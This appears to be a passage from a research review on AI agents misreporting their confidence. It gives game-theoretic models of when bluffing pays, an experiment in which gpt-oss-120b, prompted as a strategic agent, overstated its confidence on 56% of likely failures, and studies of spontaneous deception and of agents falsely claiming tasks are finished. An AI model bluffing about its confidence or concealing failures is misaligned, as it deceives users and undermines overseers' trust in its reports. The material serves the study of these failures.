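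Honest agents report their true confidence. Strategic agents send whichever report earns them more in fees over time, and they keep the fee even if the task fails. The user doesn't know which kind of agent this is or how often its tasks are easy, and can find out whether the agent can do a task only by delegating it. By assumption, the agent's own confidence is perfectly calibrated, so any false report in this game is a misreport.

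Delegating a task with success probability p is worth rp − c to the user, and doing it alone is worth r − e. The user therefore delegates when

p > 1 − (e − c)/r.

Suppose r = 10, e = 6 and c = 2. Delegating is worth 10p − 2 and working alone is worth 4, so the cutoff is p = 0.6. If the agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.2 on hard ones, a fully informed user would delegate every easy task and no hard ones.

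### How difficulty affects bluffing

Suppose also that half of the agents are honest and that the game lasts one round. Only a high report can earn a fee, so strategic agents report high confidence on every task. The user therefore gets high reports on all the easy tasks and half of the hard ones. The last two rows show the user's average gain per task compared with working alone.

| Share of tasks that are hard | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
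|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks on which an agent bluffs | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Success probability after a high report | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| User delegates after a high report | Yes | Yes | Indifferent | No |
| User's gain if all agents are honest | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| User's gain if half are strategic | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

When more tasks are hard, strategic agents have more chances to bluff, but high reports become less reliable. Once more than 60% of tasks are hard, users stop delegating, so bluffing has no effect on an agent's payoff and agents may still do it. Honest agents also lose work, because users refuse tasks that these agents would complete 90% of the time.

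Arghal and colleagues express the limit as a trust index, the odds that a high report comes from an easy task and not from a bluff. If strategic agents always report high confidence, the index equals the odds that a task is easy divided by the share of agents that are strategic. At 60% hard, this is (0.4/0.6)/0.5, or 4/3. The user needs an index of at least

(cutoff − low probability)/(high probability − cutoff) = (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.6) = 4/3.

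The region above this level is one of conditional trust, in which the user can rely on high reports, and the region below it is one of distrust. Part of the conditional trust region also allows blind trust, in which the user delegates whatever the agent reports. This can happen when the agent seems very able but possibly dishonest, because even its low reports may often come from easy tasks.

### Why honest reporting is not an equilibrium

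If every agent reported honestly and users knew it, users would take a high report to mean a 90% chance of success and delegate. A strategic agent with a hard task would then earn 2 by reporting high confidence and nothing by telling the truth. Failing wouldn't hurt its reputation, because users would assume that the task was easy and that this was the one attempt in ten that fails.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round of a two-round game. The proof assumes that the players don't settle in the last round for an outcome that is worse for both of them. Without this assumption, agents could report truthfully to users who refused every offer, but only because the reports had no effect.

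With two rounds, a strategic agent has a reputation to protect. Suppose for simplicity that all agents are equally able, half of them are honest, half of tasks are hard, and strategic agents always bluff. If the user delegates the first task and the agent fails, the user's belief that the agent is honest drops from 50% to 10%. Such an agent would succeed on only 57% of the tasks for which it reports high confidence, so the user refuses its next offer. If the agent succeeds, the belief still falls slightly, to 45%, because strategic agents report high confidence more often than honest ones, but the user delegates again.

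A bluff on a hard task thus earns the current fee but carries an 80% risk of losing the next one. Bluffing every time is worthwhile if the agent values the current fee at more than 0.8 times the next one. If it values the future more than that, it bluffs on a quarter of hard tasks. It can't stop bluffing entirely, because users would then excuse every failure and bluffing would be safe. At a rate of one quarter, a single failure leaves the user undecided about whether to forgive it, and the user forgives just enough failures to make bluffing and honesty equally profitable. Making the agent still more patient changes how often the user forgives failures but not how often the agent bluffs.

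The effect of a delegated task on trust depends on how many tasks are hard. These are the results for the same example.

| Share of tasks that are hard | Trust after one delegated task, if strategic agents always bluff | When always bluffing pays |
|---|---|---|
| Below 46% | Survives even a failure | Always |
| 46–57% | Survives a success but not a failure | Current fee matters more than 0.8 times as much as the next |
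| 57–60% | Ends in either case | Current fee matters more than the next |

A patient strategic agent therefore bluffs on every hard task when 40% of tasks are hard, but on only a quarter of hard tasks when 50% are. Its bluffs fall from 40% of all its tasks to 12.5%, so misreports can become rarer as the share of hard tasks rises, even while users still trust high reports. The 60% limit applies to a single round or to the last of several. In earlier rounds, strategic agents may bluff less often, which can keep users delegating above that limit.

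### When agents understate their confidence

An agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by reporting low confidence, since the user then does the task and never sees the agent fail. On a hard task, a low report is honest. Understating confidence on an easy task usually loses the agent a fee, so it makes sense only if users are at least as willing to delegate after a low report as after a high one.

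For that to happen, strategic agents must report high confidence more often on hard tasks than on easy ones, and there must be enough of them to reverse the meaning of the reports. If a third of agents are honest, the two rates must differ by at least 50 percentage points. If half are honest, they must differ by 100 points, and Arghal and colleagues show that no equilibrium reaches this. Understatement is therefore possible in theory only when most agents are strategic, and it always comes with some overstatement.

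### A language model as the agent

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. In the prompt, they gave the model its true chance of success, either 0.85 or 0.15, and asked it to report one of those two figures. They also described the payoffs, the user's beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability, and the weight of each round. They calculated how a rational user would respond instead of using human participants. They tested 100 combinations of beliefs and weights, with 20 attempts at each level of difficulty, and obtained 3,999 valid reports.

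The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and low confidence on fewer than 2% of those it would probably complete. Since the prompt supplied the true probability, poor calibration can't explain the false reports.

The next table compares the model's bluffing with equilibrium play. An agent counts as "patient" if it gives the current fee less than 0.85 times the weight it gives the next one. In theory, behaviour changes at that threshold.

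| Share of hard tasks on which the agent bluffs | Equilibrium | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Trust survives a failure, patient agent | 100% | 59% |
| Trust survives a failure, impatient agent | 100% | 75% |
| A failure ends trust, patient agent | 57% | 56% |
| A failure ends trust, impatient agent | 100% | 69% |

The close match in the third row is misleading because the equilibrium rate there is an average over combinations of beliefs. Across those combinations, the equilibrium rate ranges from 14% to 93%, while the model's rate stayed between 52% and 62%. Greater impatience also made the model bolder when its reputation was safe, although patience should have made no difference then.

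The prompt asked the model to predict its payoff from each report, and these predictions help to explain the gap. They were too pessimistic about the user. When a user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. When its next fee was guaranteed, it predicted that it would receive only 44% of it. But when one report had a higher predicted payoff, the model chose that report 95% of the time.

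People also lie less than their financial interest would suggest, but apparently for different reasons than gpt-oss-120b. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 experiments in which more than 44,000 people privately observed a random outcome, such as a die roll, and received more money for reporting a higher one. On average, they gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Further experiments suggested that people want both to be honest and to appear honest. The participants ran no risk of being caught lying, whereas gpt-oss-120b lied less at least partly because it overestimated that risk.

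The 56% headline figure also depends on the prompt. Four other prompts for the same game produced higher bluffing rates, from 62% to 86%. The wording also affected whether the model responded to the user's trust, to its own patience or to both. The researchers excluded a sixth prompt, which gave only the basic payoffs, because the model often treated a dishonest agent as one that must say the opposite of the truth.

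### Real questions

In a second experiment, Arghal and colleagues used the model's own estimate of its chances of answering correctly, instead of giving it a figure. They asked it multiple-choice mathematics questions both plainly and as part of the game, and took the confidence it reported when asked plainly as its estimate. They collected 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

| Measure | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
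|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Confidence when right minus confidence when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when stated confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from lower accuracy rather than misreporting. The researchers could not establish why accuracy fell. It fell by a similar amount when they shortened the game prompt, removed the limit on reply length, or dropped the instruction to reason about the user.

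The model's confidence figures became less informative in the game, which is clearer evidence that the game affected its reporting. In the game, 56% of reports were exactly 100%, and the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers halved. On questions where the model gave a confidence below 60% when asked plainly, it reported at least 60% in the game 65% of the time. Some of these increases may be random variation, because questions selected for an unusually low first figure tend to get a higher second one. Asking the same questions plainly twice would show how much of the increase is random.

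### The cost to users

Users gain more by working with an honest agent than by working alone. Arghal and colleagues calculated that the bluffing in the first experiment would remove an average of 68% of that extra gain for a user who took every report at face value.

In the example with r = 10, the user's loss from bluffing has two parts. When 80% of tasks are hard, an honest agent leaves the user 0.6 per task better off than working alone. If half of agents are strategic, a user who believes every high report ends up 1.0 worse off than working alone, a total loss of 1.6. A user who knows about the bluffing stops delegating, which avoids the 1.0 but still forgoes the 0.6. When 40% of tasks are hard, knowing about the bluffing does not reduce the loss, because the user's best response is still to delegate after every high report.

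In the calculations for gpt-oss-120b, 71% of the loss could not be recovered by any user. When every agent was strategic, the loss fell from 562% of the potential gain if all had low ability to 36% if all had high ability. A user who believed every report did better than working alone only if at least 64% of agents had high ability.

These figures depend on behaviour that the researchers did not measure. They assumed that strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the second round, where 66% of the loss occurs, although the model bluffed on only 56% of hard tasks in the first round. They also used a high-ability agent's reports for both high- and low-ability agents. In a smaller test with a different prompt, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when told that its ability was low.

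### How far the assumptions hold

A language model receives no fee when a user gives it a task, so the payoff in the game has to stand for something else, such as training that rewards answers people accept or a developer's preference for models that people use more. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback could unintentionally create such a motive, but they don't train a model in their experiment. The result also depends on the agent losing nothing when it fails in the current round. In the numerical example, if the agent lost between 2.5 and 20 points for each failure, a strategic agent playing one round would do best to report high confidence only on easy tasks. Training on a proper scoring rule uses the same principle.

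Users may also fail to notice an error, which makes bluffing safer. If half of tasks were hard and users noticed only half of failures, a bluff would carry a 40% risk of losing the next fee instead of 80%. The agent would then always bluff when the current fee mattered more than 0.4 times as much as the next.

The two-round game is a simplification, but Arghal and colleagues argue that the second round can represent the rest of a longer relationship, because all that matters then is how much the agent values its future reputation. However, a chatbot has one reputation across millions of users, so one user's bad experience may hardly affect it, while a published test may affect it a great deal. Users in the game also never delegate a task just to learn about the agent, as a cautious person might.

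The main limitation of this evidence is that the prompt assigned gpt-oss-120b a role. It described the model as strategic, explained that strategic agents need not tell the truth, and instructed it to maximise its fees. The model's false reports are clear misreports because they contradicted a probability it had just received. But they do not show how often it would misreport without that role. A prompt with the same payoffs but no role would be a useful control.

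In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had eight models choose between two options and then write a message to another player, without telling the models to deceive. In a competitive game, the number of messages that misstated the model's choice ranged from 0 of 144 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 71 of 144 for Llama 3 70B. For seven of the eight models, the number fell when the other player had already chosen and a false message could no longer help. This suggests that a payoff can encourage at least those seven models to misreport without being prompted to play a role, although the messages were about the model's choice, not its confidence.

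Results from one model may also generalize poorly to others. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, tested models on a game in which players may exaggerate a private number and opponents may challenge them. Bluffing rates ranged from 11% to 73% across models. Describing the game differently raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 8% to about 66% but left Claude Haiku's near 59%. In every case the researchers could test, the models' choices of which numbers to exaggerate didn't match the equilibrium. A simple estimate of each model's tendency to bluff predicted new choices at least as well as any equilibrium the researchers tried.

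### Learners that misread their rewards

The mistaken expectations of gpt-oss-120b resemble the starting point of the theory in *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a learner that cannot represent the true pattern of rewards. The learner chooses the best action according to its own model of rewards, and adjusts that model to fit the results of its actions. A behaviour is stable if its results seem to justify it.

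Suppose that people approve of 90% of a learner's confident answers to easy questions and 20% of those to hard ones, but the learner can represent only one approval rate for all confident answers. It earns 1 point for an approved answer and 0.5 for saying "I don't know". If 20% of questions are hard, confident answers earn 0.76 on average, so the learner answers everything confidently. It would do better to abstain on hard questions. But if it did, its estimated approval rate would rise to 0.9, and it would go back to answering hard questions confidently.

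A stronger penalty may not help. If people never approved of confident answers to hard questions, the average approval rate would fall only to 0.72 and the learner would behave as before. If 60% of questions were hard, under the original approval rates, the average would be 0.48 and the learner would stop answering. A few successes on easy questions could then lead it to start again. Xu and colleagues show mathematically that misbehaviour can be stable or can stop and restart in cycles like this. They argue that changing what the learner can represent may work where changing the rewards doesn't. In this example, it would be enough for the learner to track separate approval rates for easy and hard questions.

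The theory explains how a reward for honesty could fail, but its assumptions about what a language model can represent are hard to test. Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of models reproduced the predicted patterns of behaviour. Behaviour alone can't show that a model misunderstands its rewards, because fixed habits from training could produce the same patterns. The theory describes a learner that is mistaken about what confident answers earn. Such a learner could still know which of its answers are likely to be wrong, so the theory doesn't settle whether its confident answers are misreports.

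## What the models predict about systems in use

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested successive GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and science questions. They ranked the questions by how hard people find them. The early models often avoided a question. The later ones, which were larger and had more training in following instructions, avoided far fewer but gave many more plausible wrong answers. They did better on easy questions than on hard ones, but made errors at every level of difficulty. People who checked the answers often overlooked the mistakes on difficult questions.

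The combined model of ability, confidence and penalties can produce much of this pattern without any change in honesty. The table below uses the earlier example with an error penalty of 1 and flattened confidence that varies between questions. The newer model differs only in having one more unit of ability.

| Difficulty minus the older model's ability | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
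| Older model: abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Older model: wrong | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Newer model: abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Newer model: wrong | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The newer model makes fewer errors at the three easier levels and more at the two hardest, where the older model often abstained. If each level has the same number of questions, abstentions fall from 24% to 9% of the total and errors from 30% to 27%. On a test with mostly hard questions, errors would increase.

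The formal models make four predictions that researchers can check on current systems:

1. Confident errors become more common as questions get harder, at least until the model starts to abstain.
2. Abstention becomes more common when errors cost more.
3. Greater ability moves the onset of errors to harder questions.
4. Easy questions are nearly safe.

### Right and wrong answers on AA-Omniscience

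Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual recall that counts wrong answers separately from abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so the error penalty is 1.

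The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to mistake for the share of answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as a share of the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads the ranking with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. It therefore answers about 12% of questions wrong, which leaves 9% for partial answers and abstentions. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. A model that got 40% right and 18% wrong would have a rate of 30%, even though it made more errors and gave fewer right answers.

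Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra's accuracy is second only to Fable's, so it gives no correct answer to at least 21% of the questions, and it gives a wrong answer to at least 12% of all the questions.

By contrast, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have hallucination rates of only 4%, so they answer at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever their accuracy. Three versions of Fable have the top net scores, at 67, 65 and 64, so Carbon's net score can't exceed 64 and its accuracy can't exceed about 65%. If a right answer gained one point and a wrong answer lost one, Fable would be the better choice. Carbon could overtake it only if the penalty for a wrong answer were above about 1.3 points. At a penalty of 9 points, Fable would score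 −0.29 per question, which is worse than the zero scored by a system that never answered.

LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that abstained on everything would have a rate of zero. In 2024, bigger models tended to abstain less, but these results show that the pattern doesn't always hold. Some of the most capable models of late 2026 rarely guess when they lack the answer, while others guess more than half the time.

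Accuracy has risen quickly. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored slightly above 0. Later, on the same generation of questions, it listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%. The October 2026 revision dropped questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' net scores, so the new questions don't explain the rise to 79%. The rise fits the third prediction, but an overall percentage can't show where on the difficulty scale the remaining errors begin.

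### Whether penalties increase abstention

The second prediction has the best experimental support. Abstention almost always rose with the stated penalty in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment, and with the reward for abstaining in Jha and colleagues' training runs. The formal model was less successful at predicting the size of the change, because language models with the same threshold responded very differently.

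The penalty that developers of current systems face is harder to determine. In Kalai and colleagues' 2025 survey, most prominent benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining, but the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests, now gives some. AA-Omniscience accounts for 15 of the index's 100 points, with 10 for accuracy and 5 for "non-hallucination" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the non-hallucination score is 100% minus the hallucination rate, Fable earns about 10 of those 15 points. The table shows how that total would change if Fable handled 1% of the questions differently.

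| Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience | Right | Wrong | Neither | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 79% | 12% | 9% | 10.04 |
| Right answers replace abstentions | 80% | 12% | 8% | 10.00 |
| Wrong answers replace abstentions | 79% | 13% | 8% | 9.80 |
| Abstentions replace wrong answers | 79% | 11% | 10% | 10.28 |

Fable would lose points by replacing abstentions with right answers. Its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60% because the denominator would contain fewer questions, and this would lower the score slightly more than the extra accuracy would raise it. So under this scoring, no guess would raise Fable's expected score, however likely it is to be right. For the model with 40% right and 18% wrong, a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above about 53%.

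A scoring rule that discourages answering even when a model is certain is a poor guide to good behaviour, but it no longer favours guessing. It has probably had little effect on developers so far, because turning 1% of the questions from errors into abstentions gains Fable only a quarter of a point on the whole index, and the current weights appeared just three weeks before GPT-6.2. The high hallucination rates of the leading models are therefore not evidence for or against the prediction that penalties work.

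### An economics exam with irrelevant information

The results of a large experiment with a graduate economics exam are harder to reconcile with the theory. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 microeconomics problems, each with a single verified answer, and made a second version of each by adding a passage, usually about 37 words long, that looked relevant but left the answer unchanged. Each of 38 language models received both versions five times with a request for an explanation and five times without, which produced 45,402 scored responses. Another model, Grok 4.3, marked them against the reference solutions, and a second judge agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample.

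Without the irrelevant passage, the models got 58.7% of the answers right, ranging from 27.4% for the weakest model to 83.4% for the strongest. Adding the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and those with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop in accuracy was hard to detect from the responses to problems with the passage, because the models explained their answers 92% of the time when asked, and in 85% of responses the answer followed from the reasoning.

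In separate conversations, Akimitsu asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table divides the results into four groups by each model's rating of the version without the passage.

| Model's own rating | Right without passage | Right with passage | Loss in points | Problems never solved without passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 (easiest) | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
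| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 (hardest) | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

The first column of results partly supports the first prediction. About a third of responses were wrong in each of the two easier groups, compared with 41% and 62% in the two harder groups. The models' ratings identified the hardest problems but were otherwise a poor guide, and the correlation between rating and accuracy was only −0.185.

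The losses are harder to explain. In the easiest group, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 49.0%, which corresponds to a 0.73-unit increase in difficulty on the logistic curve. If the passage made every problem harder by the same amount, accuracy in the hardest group would fall from 38.1% to 22.9%, a loss of about 15 points. The actual loss was 6 points. The curve flattens at low success rates, but not nearly enough to account for the difference.

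Part of the pattern comes from problems that a model never solved in ten attempts without the passage. The model's results on these problems can't get any worse, and such problems were three times as common in the hardest group as in the easiest. Akimitsu found that each extra rating point reduced the damage by 1.8 percentage points across all problems, and by 1.35 with the unsolved problems removed. Among problems that a model solved at least half the time, the reduction was 0.9 points and no longer statistically significant. The direction stayed the same, but the evidence that damage is truly concentrated on problems the models consider easy is fairly weak.

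The same exclusions raised the average loss from 12.6 to 21.4 points. That increase probably includes some regression to the mean. Selecting problems for success without the passage favours problems where the model got lucky, and that luck would not carry over to the other version.

The difficulty ratings also create a problem for confidence models. On the flattened line, s = 0.35 + 0.6p, a 12-point fall in the chance of success should lower confidence by about 7 points. If the ratings had reflected the added difficulty, they would have risen. They fell instead, by 0.18 points on the ten-point scale, though this could be chance (p-value 0.07). A difficulty rating differs from confidence in an answer, and the language models gave it without attempting the problem. Even so, the result suggests that a single line can't relate confidence to ability in every case, because an irrelevant passage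 can make a problem much harder without making it look harder.

Nothing in the experiment suggests that these errors were misreports. A model that solves the short version and fails the long one has the knowledge in some sense, but the passage may have misdirected its reasoning.

### Errors on easy questions

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the other end of the scale. In *Humanity's First Exam*, they gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers measured how often a model was right on a single attempt, and how often it consistently got a whole family right over repeated attempts.

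The top five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single attempt. They succeeded consistently on an average of 85.8% of families, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies the highest scorer as GPT-6.2 Astra. Among 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lowest score was 18.6%, although each model could solve at least 98.5% of families when allowed several tries.

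If a model must answer each of a family's four variants correctly four times to succeed with that family, and each answer has an independent 97% chance of being right, the model would succeed with 0.97^16, or 61%, of families. The much higher measured figure would then mean that errors cluster, with very few in most families and repeated errors in a minority. An average success probability doesn't show this difference, which matters to a user who keeps asking the same kind of question.

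The single-attempt results are consistent with the logistic curve, which never quite reaches 1. A success probability of 97% corresponds to a question whose difficulty is 3.5 units below the model's ability. But the curve can't explain why these questions and not others cause the errors. Kelly and colleagues point out that AI systems have recently made formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, while current models still fail tasks that people find simple. A theory with one ability per model can't describe a system that is far better than most people at mathematics but worse at counting mugs.

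Images appeared in 316 of the 544 questions, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% from miscounting objects. A version of the curve with separate abilities for vision and text would fit better, but it would have more constants to estimate.

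The researchers kept an initial question for the exam only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they preferred questions on which failure would look absurd. As with the trick questions in Juslin and colleagues' review, this selection makes models look less reliable than they are on a random sample, so the exam doesn't measure how often models fail on ordinary easy questions.

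Whether the fourth prediction is true therefore depends on what "easy" means. Easy questions are safe by definition if the model rarely fails on them, but they are not safe if "easy" means that people find them simple. Easy questions can also cause many of a user's errors because there are many of them. If 95% of someone's questions have an error rate of 3% and the other 5% have an error rate of 50%, more than half of the errors are on the easy questions.

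### False claims of finished work

Agents make another kind of confident error when they report that an unfinished task is complete. They still have many shortcomings to disclose. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed OpenAI's test with a broken search tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the tendency to conceal a failure can change a great deal from one model to the next. But because the tool is always broken, the test measures disclosure at only one level of difficulty and can't show whether false claims increase as tasks get harder.

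An increase in the total number of misreports would not be enough to show a growing tendency to misreport. For example, an agent might complete each step of a task with probability 0.98, admit 90% of its failures, and always report its successes correctly.

| Steps in the task | 10 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent completes the task | 82% | 45% | 20% |
| Agent falsely claims to have completed it | 1.8% | 5.5% | 8.0% |
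| Share of its "done" reports that are false | 2% | 11% | 29% |

False claims of success become more than four times as common as tasks lengthen from 10 to 80 steps, even though the agent is just as likely to report a failure honestly. Among the success claims a user reads, the share that are false rises even more, because true ones become rarer. To find out whether difficulty makes an agent less honest, a developer has to divide false claims by failures at each level of difficulty, rather than by all tasks.

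That ratio still mixes mistakes with misreports. An agent that writes a faulty program, sees it pass a weak test and reports success has made a mistake. If the test fails and the agent reports that it passed, the log contradicts the report. Longer tasks could increase both, since they leave more room for unnoticed errors and produce longer logs in which an early failure is easy to miss. The failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined often contained evidence against the error, but that doesn't prove the agent took it into account when it wrote the final message.

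In a better experiment, researchers would plant a known failure, such as a failing test, in tasks of different lengths and confirm that the agent had read the result. They could then ask the agent for a final report and separately ask it a neutral question about the test. If agents that answered the question correctly made more false reports on longer tasks, that would be good evidence that misreporting increases with difficulty.

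### What the models leave out

The curves treat the success probability as a fixed property of a model and a question. With search, it also depends on what the model finds. If search finds the right document 80% of the time and the model reads it correctly 95% of the time, its chance of getting an obscure birthday right rises from 1 in 365 to about 76%. In the remaining 20% of cases, any answer is still a guess, but an empty search result is a clear sign that the model lacks the answer, so calibration should be easier with search than without it. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* also reports that search tools help models with factual questions.

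On a long task, an agent can check its work, ask the user a question, or hand over the part it has finished, as well as answer or abstain. Checking can matter more than ability at single steps. Suppose an agent has a 0.98 chance of success at each step of a 40-step task. If it stops to check its work after every 10 steps and repairs 80% of faulty blocks, its chance of completing the task correctly rises from 45% to 86%. The number of steps is then a bad measure of difficulty, because two agents with the same error rate per step can have very different results depending on how they check their work.

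People also tend to bring harder questions to a more capable system, which can completely hide an improvement. In the next example, both models answer every question, and the newer one has one more unit of ability.

| | Error rate on easy questions | Error rate on hard questions | Share of hard questions | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 12% | 73% | 20% | 24% |
| Newer model | 5% | 50% | 60% | 32% |

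The newer model makes fewer errors on both kinds of question, but its users see more errors overall. Researchers therefore can't use complaints and error counts from ordinary use to test the third prediction unless they also measure how hard the questions are.

Users also change what they do when a model abstains. Hacks/Hackers suggests that a model that hedges more may be more useful to journalists than one that always answers, but this depends on what the journalist does after the model says "I don't know". A journalist might look up the fact in an archive, which avoids the error, or ask a chatbot that always guesses. Suppose a calibrated model abstains on a set of questions that it would get wrong 73% of the time. If users take half of these questions to an equally able model that always answers, they still receive wrong answers to about 37% of the whole set. A developer that measures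 only its own model's replies would record none of these errors.

Repeated abstention may also have slower effects. Users may stop asking a cautious model hard questions, or reword their prompts until it answers. Users of a bold model may start checking its claims, which lowers the acceptance rate f, or they may stop checking after a run of correct answers, which raises f. The reporting games include some of this adjustment, but they assume that users know the structure of the game and respond to it perfectly.

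### A test that the models could fail

Any of these models can fit a set of results after the fact if it has enough adjustable constants. The flattened line has two, the spread of confidence adds a third, and adjusting the penalty and acceptance rate can account for most of the remaining mismatch. A fair test is therefore to fit the constants on one range of difficulty and use them to predict results in another.

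The economics exam gives a rough example of how predicting accuracy on harder questions from easier ones can fail. A logistic curve fitted to accuracy in the three groups of questions that the models rated easier, using the middle of each rating range, predicts 60% accuracy in the hardest group, but actual accuracy was 38%. The error may come from the models' own ratings, which are a poor measure of difficulty, rather than from the curve. Difficulty estimates based on other models' results would be better. Using results from the model being tested would make the prediction circular.

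The incentive part of the theory has to be tested separately, by comparing the theory with alternatives that leave incentives out. In the simplest alternative, the model answers every question. In a stronger one, it abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.5, regardless of the penalty for an error. The table shows the share of questions the model would answer wrongly in each case, using the same flattened and varying confidence as before.

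| Difficulty minus ability | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Threshold follows the penalty, L = 1 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Threshold follows the penalty, L = 3 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three columns, the first three rows are identical, so a good fit to easy and medium questions at L = 1 says nothing about incentives. Harder questions separate the model that answers everything from the other two. Only a change in the penalty can separate a fixed habit of caution from a response to the score. The test would proceed as follows:

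1. Estimate each question's difficulty from the results of other models.
2. On the easier questions, with a stated penalty of 1, record the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions of the model under test, along with a measure of its held confidence.
3. Fit the curve, the confidence line and its spread to these results.
4. Before collecting any more data, publish predictions for the harder questions at penalties of 1 and 3, from the incentive model and from both rivals.
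5. Compare the predictions with the results, using a proper scoring rule that gives credit for accurate probabilities.

A sample of 100 questions is enough to tell the two predictions apart. At L = 1 and a difficulty one unit above the model's ability, they are 39% and 73% wrong answers, and the margin of error is about 10 points. An answer key keeps the acceptance rate close to zero, so a lenient grader can't explain the outcome. Testing several wordings of the penalty would guard against the problem Kumaran and colleagues had with Gemma, which barely responded to the first wording.

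If abstention were the same at both penalties under every wording, the incentive term would not improve predictions for that language model. If abstention rose with the penalty by the predicted amount, the term would be justified, but only for questions that state a penalty. Predicting answers to ordinary requests, which state no penalty, also requires an assumption about the penalty that training has led the language model to act on.
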